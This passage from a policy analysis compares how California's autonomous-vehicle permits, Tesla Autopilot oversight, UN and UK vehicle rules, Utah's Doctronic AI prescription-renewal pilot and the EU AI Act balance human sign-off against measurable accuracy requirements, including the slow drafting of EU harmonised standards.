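A company that wants to put driverless cars on California's roads must get three permits in turn from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The first allows it to test cars with a trained driver at the wheel, and the second to test them with nobody at the wheel. Only the third, for deployment, allows it to offer the cars to the public.

For years, the best-known data from the testing stages were reports of *disengagements*, the moments when the software fails or the test driver takes over for safety. Companies reported them to the DMV once a year, together with their test mileage, and reported collisions within ten days. Supervision therefore produced a measure of how often the software needed human intervention, but a rough one, because companies drove on different roads and used their own judgment about which takeovers mattered for safety. The DMV also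 did not require a company to reach a particular disengagement rate before removing the driver.

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV announced a thorough revision of its autonomous vehicle rules (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company must now drive at least 50,000 test miles in each of the two testing stages (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). It must also submit a "structured safety case", an organised argument, with evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV's drafts had expanded reporting duties to cover system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck in the road.

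Heavy trucks must drive at least 500,000 miles in each stage. California previously barred driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so the supervised stage for trucks replaced a ban.

Each step has a numerical threshold, but it measures how much a company has tested, not how well its cars drove. The threshold is also low. American police record roughly two crashes per million miles driven. A car that crashed ten times as often would average one crash in 50,000 miles, and would have a better than one in three chance of finishing the stage without crashing. Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.3 per 100 million miles in 2023. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death before anyone could be confident that it was no deadlier than ordinary traffic.

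The mileage rule therefore excludes companies with little experience, and the DMV has to judge everything else from the safety case. The DMV can also reverse its decision, as it did in October 2023 when it suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after a Cruise driverless car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road while pulling over.

One version of a system's record may be weak evidence of how the next version will perform. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that a company must have its permit modified before making any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days the cars operate, and that a modification can require more test miles.

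California's safety drivers seem to have complemented performance requirements. They supplied data about the software, and the DMV later asked for more evidence while keeping the supervised stage. The DMV did not set a minimum mileage until 2026, but the safety drivers are a poor explanation for that delay, because until then it had no minimum for cars with nobody at the wheel either.

### A driver who never stops supervising

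These permits apply only to vehicles that can drive without constant human control or monitoring. Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road at all times. It is therefore classed as driver assistance, and Tesla could sell it in California without test miles or a safety case. This scope exemption is based on human supervision and has no end date. Tesla never asked for permission to let drivers stop watching the road, so it never had to show that they could do so safely.

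No federal safety standard specifies how well driver-assistance software must steer or how reliably it must detect a stopped vehicle. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against the standards that do exist, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act after a car is on sale if it finds a safety defect.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after cars using it had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes when it closed the case in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and those crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA found 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash, long enough for an attentive driver to react. It concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected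 of Autopilot and what it could do.

In December 2023, during NHTSA's investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. The defect, according to the recall notice, was that the controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing Autosteer, the steering feature. Tesla didn't accept NHTSA's analysis but sent the cars a software update that added more prominent alerts, extra attention checks and a suspension of Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked, because updated cars were still crashing and drivers could undo part of the change.

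The cars had failed to stop for obstacles in plain view. Because the law treated the driver as responsible for noticing those obstacles, the recall was meant to make drivers supervise more attentively, and nobody set a test that Autosteer had to pass.

It's harder to say that the driver's responsibility caused the lack of a test. Federal standards contain no driving test for fully driverless cars either, which suggests that American regulators were slow to regulate driving software in general. And in 2024 NHTSA issued a standard with track tests for automatic emergency braking, another feature that assists a responsible driver. California gives the critics a better example, because its rules require test miles for driving systems but exempt those that a person has to monitor.

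### Tests for the car itself

Most of Europe, Japan and many other countries apply vehicle regulations agreed at the United Nations, which require an authority to approve each type of car before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways while the person in the driver's seat looks away. If the system signals that person to take over and they don't respond within ten seconds, it must stop the car safely.

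The regulation states in numbers what the system must be able to do. When a slower car cuts in from the next lane, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time equivalent of the distance needed to lose that speed while braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allow for the brakes to respond. If the automated car is 10 metres per second (36 km/h) faster, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of just under 12 metres. The duty applies if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. An engineer can stage this on a test track and see whether the cars touch.

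A rule this exact suits a narrow task better than city driving, where nobody can list every situation in advance. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, which its parent body was due to vote on in June. It relies more on a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring of cars on the road, alongside track and road tests.

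Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is more demanding than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, but the Act doesn't define it as a crash rate. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

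To qualify as self-driving under the Act, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally while no individual is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A company therefore can't make up for weak software by promising an alert driver. The person in the driving seat is not liable for how the car drives itself; the company that obtained the authorisation is responsible instead.

The UN rules also cover driver assistance. They have long limited how sharply assisted steering may take a bend, and a 2024 regulation added requirements for detecting inattentive drivers. Carmakers in countries that apply these rules therefore face performance tests even for systems that a driver must supervise indefinitely, which counts against the idea that making a human responsible inevitably prevents such tests.

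### Doctronic in Utah

Utah has applied the idea of a supervised stage to medicine. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend state rules for an individual company to learn whether the rules need changing. The office's first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their current medicine. The chatbot checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and symptoms. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances, and it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

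The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews it afterwards.
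3. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The office has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within that group and the office has approved the move. With a single total of 250, most of the prescriptions could have been for blood pressure pills, leaving the office with little evidence about blood thinners. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

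The agreement lists the rate at which doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been stricter with other companies. Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines, needs more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to the office's comparison of the two pilots. Companies whose AI recommends new treatments need at least 95 percent agreement from two independent doctors per prescription, and their systems must not have missed any case they should have stopped.

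| | What ends the supervision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in California | 50,000 test miles per stage and a safety case | The DMV |
| Tesla Autopilot | Nothing | Nobody |
| Doctronic | 250 filled prescriptions per group of medicines, with no minimum agreement rate in the signed agreement | Utah's AI office |
| Legion | Agreement above 98 percent, then above 99 percent | Utah's AI office |

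Utah's agreements also expire. Doctronic's first term ran for a year, to October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision from the office. If the office did nothing, the ordinary law on prescribing would apply again, whereas Autopilot stays on the road if nobody makes a decision. The time limit puts pressure on the company to produce evidence and on the state to review it.

#### Who sees the data

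Doctronic reports to the office every month on how many renewals its AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm to patients. It also promised in its proposal to share the benchmark results with the state medical board. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot.

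The next day, the state refused to pause the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials reasoned that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor was reviewing every refill. They invited the board to examine the agreement rates, and the two sides later set up a working group. The state used human review as a reason not to pause the system, much as critics of sign-off rules would expect. Its argument was fair as long as the doctors really checked, but it no longer applies in phase two, when the medicine may reach the patient before a doctor sees the file.

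One public summary, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the cases where doctors and the AI disagreed as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

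Results for the first five months followed in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who thought the AI had been too cautious in 31 percent of them.

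In July the pilot was still in phase one, but the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check a 10 percent sample of renewals in phase two, whereas the signed agreement requires doctors to review every renewal in that phase.

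### Does agreement with a doctor show that the AI is safe?

In the five-month results, the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered, so a doctor and the AI could agree and both be wrong for the same reason. If a patient forgot to mention a new heart drug that interacts with the renewed one, neither would know about the interaction, and the case would count as agreement. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make Doctronic obtain patients' existing health records. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists stronger requirements on records among the changes to the pilot.

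The agreement rate also depends on how carefully the doctor checks. The reviewers in the published results were Doctronic's own physicians. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supported the board's call for a suspension, warns that supervision under time pressure can become "rubber-stamp approval", which would raise the agreement rate. The group wants medical boards to require records of when doctors step in or overrule the software.

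The reported figures may overstate how often the AI was right. In total, 97 percent of all recommended renewals were considered appropriate by at least one doctor, but a second doctor looked at a case only when the first declined to approve it, so the second review could only raise that percentage. If a second doctor had also checked the renewals that the first one approved, they might have doubted some of them.

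Even with a high minimum, a company that must reach a fixed agreement rate has a reason to prefer lenient reviewers. According to the state's slides, doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If two careful doctors agree on only 91 percent of renewals, even an excellent AI would struggle to reach 98 percent unless the reviewers deferred to it. Legion's narrower range of drugs may well produce fewer disagreements, but it doesn't remove the incentive to choose lenient reviewers.

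The sample is also small. If doctors checked 250 renewals and found no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent. Repeating the count for each group of medicines ensures that the office sees every kind of drug, but it doesn't narrow that range within any one group.

The office could collect better evidence. Doctors could decide each case before seeing the AI's answer, as the expert readers did in the trial of IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening software. The office could add invented patients with known drug interactions and count how many of those interactions the AI and the doctors miss. It could also follow real patients who renewed through the AI and compare their hospital admissions and side effects with those of patients who renewed in the usual way. The independent evaluation that the state has commissioned would be a good place to start using these methods.

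AI prescription renewal should be compared with the usual way of renewing prescriptions, which is far from perfect. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical contact with the patient. People who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment may also come to harm, and a study of agreement rates leaves them out. If the AI asks about side effects every time and a busy clinic doesn't, the AI could be safer than the clinic even if it makes mistakes that a careful doctor would have caught.

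The first phase could also give a false picture of the system patients eventually use. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) counts the early review by doctors among the pilot's safeguards but also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool that has already been accepted. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have called some of its referrals too cautious.

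By phase three, few doctors would be looking for mistakes. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of those renewals is a dangerous mistake. Doctors who review 10 percent of renewals would come across such a mistake about once every ten months, and would still have to recognise it.

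## The EU AI Act: human oversight, accuracy and the order in which standards arrive

California and Utah let a company start under supervision and collect evidence as it goes. Under the EU's AI Act, every *high-risk* system must meet requirements for human oversight (Article 14) and for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) before it goes on sale. These systems include AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs, scoring credit applicants, marking exams and recognising faces. They also include AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts, if the product needs an outside safety assessment.

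The critics therefore find little support in the text of the Act, apart from an exemption in Article 6(3). They find more in the technical standards meant to fill in the details, where a draft on human oversight has gone out for comment before any draft on accuracy.

### Who owes what

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A software company that sells a credit model to a bank is the provider, and the bank is the deployer.

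| | Human oversight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it; build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer | Achieve an "appropriate" level throughout the system's life; declare the level and the metrics in the instructions |
| Deployer | Assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority | No target of its own, but it must follow the instructions and monitor the system |

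Most of Article 14 concerns what an AI system must allow its human overseer to do. According to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its results, to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. But Article 14 doesn't generally require a loan officer, for example, to confirm each refusal. As Baum and Laux describe it, the provider has to build in a way to intervene, and the bank has to find someone capable of using it.

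A bank could easily fail to give its overseers enough authority. The compliance guide *EU AI Act human oversight* argues that this is the quality they most often lack. For example, an officer doesn't really have the power to override the system if their manager treats every override as an exception to be reviewed.

Providers who break either article face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Article 15 is therefore a performance requirement in the sense used here, though a vague one.

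### Why "appropriate" has no number

Article 15, also on the AI Act Service Desk, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Under recital 74, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

A single accuracy figure could hardly cover every system on the list. An error rate of 1% would be exceptionally good for a credit model, but a face recognition system that wrongly matched 1% of people would be useless in a busy railway station. Accuracy also has to be measured differently for each system. A credit model needs to estimate risk correctly, a face recognition system needs a low rate of false matches, and for a CV sorter there may be no agreed right answer to compare with.

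It is also normal for a European product law to leave out a number like the accuracy level missing from Article 15. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, explains that since 1985 the EU's "New Approach" has limited such laws to essential requirements, with technical standards supplying the detail. Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch either, so the missing number in Article 15 doesn't show that legislators cared less about accuracy than about oversight.

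In the meantime, the provider sets its own accuracy thresholds. Article 9, on risk management, requires it to define metrics and thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them. The provider of the bank's model could decide that predicted defaults must fall within 10 percent of actual defaults, test this, and declare the result in the instructions. An authority could then object that 10 percent is too loose, or that the provider should have checked borrowers under 25 separately. The AI Act thus goes further than the Digital Services Act, under which a platform can publish a very high error rate and still comply. But because there is no official figure, the authority would have to base its objection on the state of the art.

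Article 15 also requires the Commission to work with specialist measurement bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline.

### Can a provider trade one duty for the other?

A provider must comply with both articles, because Article 8 requires high-risk systems to meet all the requirements in the part of the Act that contains them. Article 14 describes oversight as aimed particularly at risks that persist despite the other requirements, which include accuracy. Under Article 9, the provider must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and then control the risks it can't eliminate.

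The drafting history supports the same conclusion. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained the articles on human oversight and accuracy, and it required an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Legislators didn't write an accuracy requirement and then weaken it because they had added human oversight.

The word "appropriate" could still allow an offset. If the required accuracy depends on the intended purpose, a provider can describe its model as a tool for officers who will check every result, and argue that a lower level of accuracy is enough. In the earlier worked example, the reviewer reduced 500 errors in 10,000 decisions to 395. A provider that counted her corrections could present a model with a 5 percent error rate as part of a process with an error rate below 4 percent.

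The wording of Article 15 counts against this, because it requires the *system* to achieve the accuracy. The provider should therefore declare a 5 percent error rate. The Act leaves room for the provider to argue that 5 percent is appropriate when somebody will check the results. An authority might reasonably agree for some uses, as the FDA did when it let triage software rely on radiologists reading every scan, but it should at least ask for evidence of how many errors the officers catch.

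### Two people for a face match

The Act's strictest sign-off rule concerns *remote biometric identification*, which compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the authority to reject it have each checked and confirmed it. This is the only place where the Act prescribes a number of reviewers.

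The reason given in Recital 73 is that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. In Mishcon de Reya's copy, the two people may come from one or more organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system.

Suppose a football club's cameras compare 100,000 spectators with a list of banned fans, ten of whom are in the crowd. The system recognises nine of the ten. It also wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the other spectators, so it flags about 100 innocent people. The club assigns two reviewers to check each match, and each rejects 40 percent of false matches and 1 percent of correct ones. If they judge independently, both will confirm a false match 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

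| False matches by the system | Human review | Innocent people stopped | Banned people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 100 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Two people | 36 | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Two people | 4 | 9 |

With the less accurate system, four out of five people the club stops are innocent, even after two reviewers have checked every match. That share is lower with a system that produces a tenth as many false matches, even without reviewers, and lower still with them. Accuracy and review multiply each other's effect in this example, so a legislator has good reason to want both.

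The calculation assumes that the reviewers are independent. If the second one sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match and just agrees, the pair will catch 40 percent of false matches instead of 64 percent. The draft standard on human oversight apparently addresses this. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft's table of contents in August 2026, and it includes a clause on mechanisms for keeping reviewers independent. The draft standard on logging has a clause on recording who took part in the review.

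According to Mishcon de Reya, the two-person check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to deportation or, as happened in Detroit, a wrongful arrest. Article 15 still applies under this exception, so police could have a duty to use accurate software without having to get a second person to check its matches.

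Critics can fairly point out that legislators specified the number of reviewers but not a maximum rate of false matches. Face recognition accuracy can be measured, and NIST, the American standards agency, has published error rates for competing algorithms for many years. Those rates vary with the cameras, the lighting and the size of the database, so a single limit in the statute might have worked poorly. But the 2021 proposal included both the two-person check and the duty of accuracy, and there is no evidence that one weakened the other.

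### How Article 6(3) lets systems out

A system can appear on the Annex III list and still escape both Article 14 and Article 15. Article 6(3) removes a system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers systems intended to do any of the following:

1. perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
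2. improve the result of something a person has already done, such as polishing the language of a letter;
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless there is "proper human review";
4. prepare for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing files.

The third condition is a scope exemption that depends on human review. The Act gives the example of software that flags marks that appear inconsistent with a teacher's usual grading pattern. The teacher has already marked the exams, and the software may affect a mark only if a person properly reviews the case. The provider of such software does not have to prove its accuracy under Article 15.

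This is sensible if the teacher looks at each flagged exam afresh. But a tool that flags departures from past practice treats that practice as the standard. If a school's examiners have long been too harsh on essays by pupils who learned the language late, the software would flag an examiner who marks those essays fairly, and she might lower her marks to match her colleagues'. An accuracy test against independently marked essays could reveal the problem, but the exemption means the provider doesn't have to run one.

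The Act doesn't define "proper" review. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the definition matters a lot, because many reviewers accept a wrong suggestion while believing they have checked it.

#### The limit on profiling

The exemption is narrow because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their finances, reliability or performance at work. Credit models and software that ranks job applicants both do this. A New York employer can avoid an audit by giving the software's score less weight, but under the AI Act, software that scores applicants is high-risk however the employer uses the score.

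The limit may even apply to the Act's own example, because software that analyses one teacher's marking arguably evaluates her performance at work. If so, the condition based on human review covers very little, roughly just tools that look for patterns in decisions without evaluating the people who made them or the people they affect.

Still, the Commission's 2021 proposal had no such exemption and treated every system on the Annex III list as high-risk. In 2022 the member states proposed exempting systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and negotiators agreed on the present conditions in December 2023. As in New York and California, the final text exempted some systems that an early draft would have covered, partly because a person stays in charge. The EU exempted a smaller group, and three of its four conditions depend on what the software does and don't mention review.

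#### Guidelines and the 2026 amendment

The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on the classification, with practical examples. Only draft guidelines existed in May, according to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions. Providers have therefore had little official help in determining what counts as proper human review.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not change the wording of Articles 6(3), 14 or 15, but it reduced what exempt providers must disclose. They must still assess their system in writing before selling it, give the assessment to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. Legislators kept the registration requirement, which the Commission had wanted to abolish, but removed two items from the form: a short summary of the provider's reasons and a list of the countries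 where the system is available.

The provider must still register which of the four conditions it relies on. This is an advantage over New York's law, where an exempt employer looks the same as one that is breaking the rules. Once the database is running, anyone will be able to count the providers that claim the condition based on human review, except in areas such as policing and migration, where entries are not public. Without the summary, though, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a claim is plausible.

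### One deferral for both duties

The amending regulation also postponed the high-risk requirements. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators deferred the whole block of requirements, so the new dates cover both human oversight and accuracy.

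The stated reasons for the delay were that standards and guidance were late and national authorities were not ready. Legislators didn't tell companies to rely on a human reviewer in the meantime. If they had brought in Article 14 (human oversight) on time and deferred Article 15 (accuracy), the critics would have had an almost perfect example of human sign-off postponing substantive standards.

If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date and never significantly changes its design, the requirements generally don't apply to it, or to new copies of the same model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could run for years without having to meet the oversight or accuracy requirements. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The deferral therefore delays both sets of requirements for new systems and exempts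 some older systems from both.

Other parts of the regulation confirm that the duties are separate. The Commission may limit a requirement for AI in certain products if another EU product law already gives protection equivalent to that requirement, so a strict rule on human oversight in another law wouldn't justify dropping the duty of accuracy. Some manufacturers may assess their own products if they follow official standards. For a product with high-risk AI, those standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, must cover all the requirements, so a standard on human oversight alone won't be enough.

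### What a standard adds

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that, once cited in the EU's Official Journal, gives those who follow it a presumption of complying with the law. Following it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* explains that the presumption extends only to the requirements the standard covers.

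The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21, set up in 2021. The work has run very late. The record for CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft that now covers logging, shows that it was due to go out for comment in February 2025, but it did not go out until 28 May 2026.

Articles 14 and 15 will apply on their new dates even if no standard exists. Without an accuracy standard, providers would have to make their own case that they comply, and authorities would have no agreed test to hold them to. Biometric systems could face a stricter check, because a provider that hasn't applied harmonised standards or similar specifications must bring in an outside assessor instead of assessing its own system.

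### From two drafts to five

In 2025 JTC 21 split its "trustworthiness framework" into two parts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported in November that one part covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other covered accuracy and robustness.

That October, CEN and CENELEC had taken unusual steps to speed up the standards. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They also allowed a draft to skip its final vote if national members approved it at the comment stage. Some of the committee's experts objected.

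The oversight and accuracy parts advanced almost together over the winter. According to ETUC's newsletter of February 2026, the drafters circulated revised versions of both in December. The working group dealt with the last objections to the oversight part on 7 and 9 January, and to the accuracy part three weeks later, on 28 and 30 January. It then sent the oversight part to the Commission, and the accuracy part was due to follow at about the time the newsletter came out.

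After that, work on human oversight and work on accuracy diverged. By March, the register of ISS, the Serbian standards body, listed a third part of EN 18229, *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), covering transparency and human oversight. By the end of May, DIN listed the third part as covering only human oversight. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg list of major projects, included logging, transparency and oversight but no general standard on accuracy or robustness.

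BSI, the British standards body, issued the oversight draft for comment on 30 July (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. DIN had registered accuracy and robustness as new projects, numbered 4 and 5, on 4 August.

| Standard | Article it supports | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | Published in July, cited in the Official Journal in October |
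| Risk management | 9 | Draft out for comment in May |
| Logging | 12 | Draft out for comment in May |
| Human oversight | 14 | Draft out for comment from 30 July |
| Transparency | 13 | German draft dated January 2027 |
| Accuracy | 15 | Registered in Germany in August, no draft listed |
| Robustness | 15 | Registered in Germany in August, no draft listed |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Commission previewed a draft by November 2025; still in development in July 2026 |

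The draft of part 2 that DIN, the German standards body, lists for January 2027 is probably not the missing draft on accuracy. DIN gives it the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but describes its subject as transparency. The StandICT.eu project, which tracks standards, also lists part 2 as covering transparency.

Neither the German records nor the foreword of the logging draft gives a reason for the split. It may have been made to match the Commission's request. The request named ten areas, according to Longterm Wiki, including record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness as separate items, and each now has its own part. Smaller parts also let the Commission cite whatever is finished without waiting for the rest.

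The split separated human oversight from logging and transparency, and accuracy from robustness. Oversight and accuracy were already in different documents in 2025. The remaining question is why two drafts that were three weeks apart in January were at least several months apart by the autumn.

### Did oversight hold accuracy back?

The critics can argue that work on human oversight postpones work on accuracy. The same working group is responsible for all five parts, and its experts have limited time, so the weeks they spend on human oversight are taken from accuracy.

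The rest of the timetable doesn't fit well with the idea that the committee favoured human review over demands on the system. The first standard the Commission cited was EN 18286, on quality management, which concerns how a provider organises its work. Risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), dated May) and logging also reached the comment stage before oversight did. Transparency also fell behind oversight, though human oversight isn't generally seen as a replacement for it. Cybersecurity, which Article 15 puts alongside accuracy, had a draft with the Commission about two months before oversight did, which is hard to explain if the committee was favouring human review.

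Experts were also working on accuracy in other standards. By February, a standard on evaluating language systems had gone through a round of comments and been approved, and another covers computer vision. These are narrower than the general accuracy standard, but they deal with the practical task of measuring the quality of a system's results.

#### Accuracy is harder to standardise

The most likely rival explanation is that a general accuracy standard is hard to write. According to StandICT.eu, part 4 is "not specific to any particular sector", so the same document has to cover exam marking, credit scoring and face recognition. An override button works in much the same way in all three, but accuracy has to be measured differently in each. The separate standards for language and vision suggest that experts find it easier to set accuracy standards for one type of task at a time.

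*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to a system's performance, and aims to connect the legal terms with machine learning research. To assess robustness, a provider has to decide which disruptions to test, such as blurred photographs or a recession, and how much loss of accuracy is tolerable under each.

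This explanation is compatible with the view of Langer and colleagues, who think auditors can check accuracy more easily than human oversight. They mean checking a given system against a given threshold, which is routine once a lender, for example, has chosen a measure and a margin. The committee's difficulty is telling thousands of providers how to choose them.

A standard could let providers choose their own measure and threshold, but require every provider to justify the measure, set the threshold in advance, test on fresh data from the intended setting, and report results for different groups with a margin of error. The FDA's rules for autonomous retinal software work much like this and set no minimum score. The working group had also completed a version covering accuracy and robustness by about February, so the task was evidently possible. Difficulty probably explains why accuracy was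 a few weeks behind in January, but it explains what happened next less well.

The Commission may have asked for changes when it saw the accuracy draft, or the working group may have decided that the draft needed more work once robustness became a separate document. The group may also have put the more finished parts first. ETUC notes that ongoing standards projects are confidential, so outsiders can't easily find out what happened.

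On this evidence, the order of the standards gives the critics little support. Providers may get an agreed way to prove human oversight before they get one for accuracy, but this does not show that the oversight standard delayed the accuracy standard.

#### What the oversight draft may require

The oversight draft might also make accuracy harder to ignore. DIN's table of contents for the draft lists clauses on how fast an overseer has to react, what to do when nobody could intervene in time, overload, and "Testing for automation bias". To run that last test, a provider needs some outputs that it knows are wrong, and to make the test realistic, it has to learn how its system fails.

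The draft also has a clause on "limitations on residual risk" for oversight measures that the deployer carries out. If the heading is accurate, the clause would limit how much risk a provider can leave for the deployer's staff to handle. That would narrow the room that the word "appropriate" leaves for an offset. A weak final text could widen it by letting a provider treat a well-documented reviewer as a sufficient safeguard against most of its system's errors.

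#### Time left before December 2027

EN 18286 gives an idea of how long the remaining steps take. Its working group agreed on a text on 14 October 2025. The draft then failed its first vote, on both the number of countries in favour and their population, and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC still published the standard by July 2026, as they announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October 2026, a year after the working group's agreement.

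At that pace, the working group would have to agree on an accuracy text by about December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before Article 15 starts to apply to hiring and credit software. The group can build on the February version, and a successful first vote would save time. The logging standard suggests a slower pace, since CEN lists its expected publication as May 2027, a year after the draft went out for comment. If the accuracy standard takes that long, providers will have to decide for themselves how to show that their systems are accurate enough for at least the first months under Article 15.

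## What evidence would separate a complement from a substitute

The AI Act's accuracy standard is running behind the one on human oversight, but nobody can observe when it would have arrived if the committee had never worked on oversight. Every other case lacks the same counterfactual. Researchers can partly make up for this by looking for situations in which critics and defenders of sign-off rules would expect different outcomes.

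### Where the predictions differ

| Route | If sign-off is a substitute | If sign-off is a complement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope exemption | Firms add nominal reviewers where a reviewer removes a duty, and rarely elsewhere | Firms add reviewers where they improve decisions, whether or not this removes a duty |
| Offset | Assessors accept worse measured performance when a reviewer is present | Assessors demand the same performance either way, and may also ask for proof that the reviewer helps |
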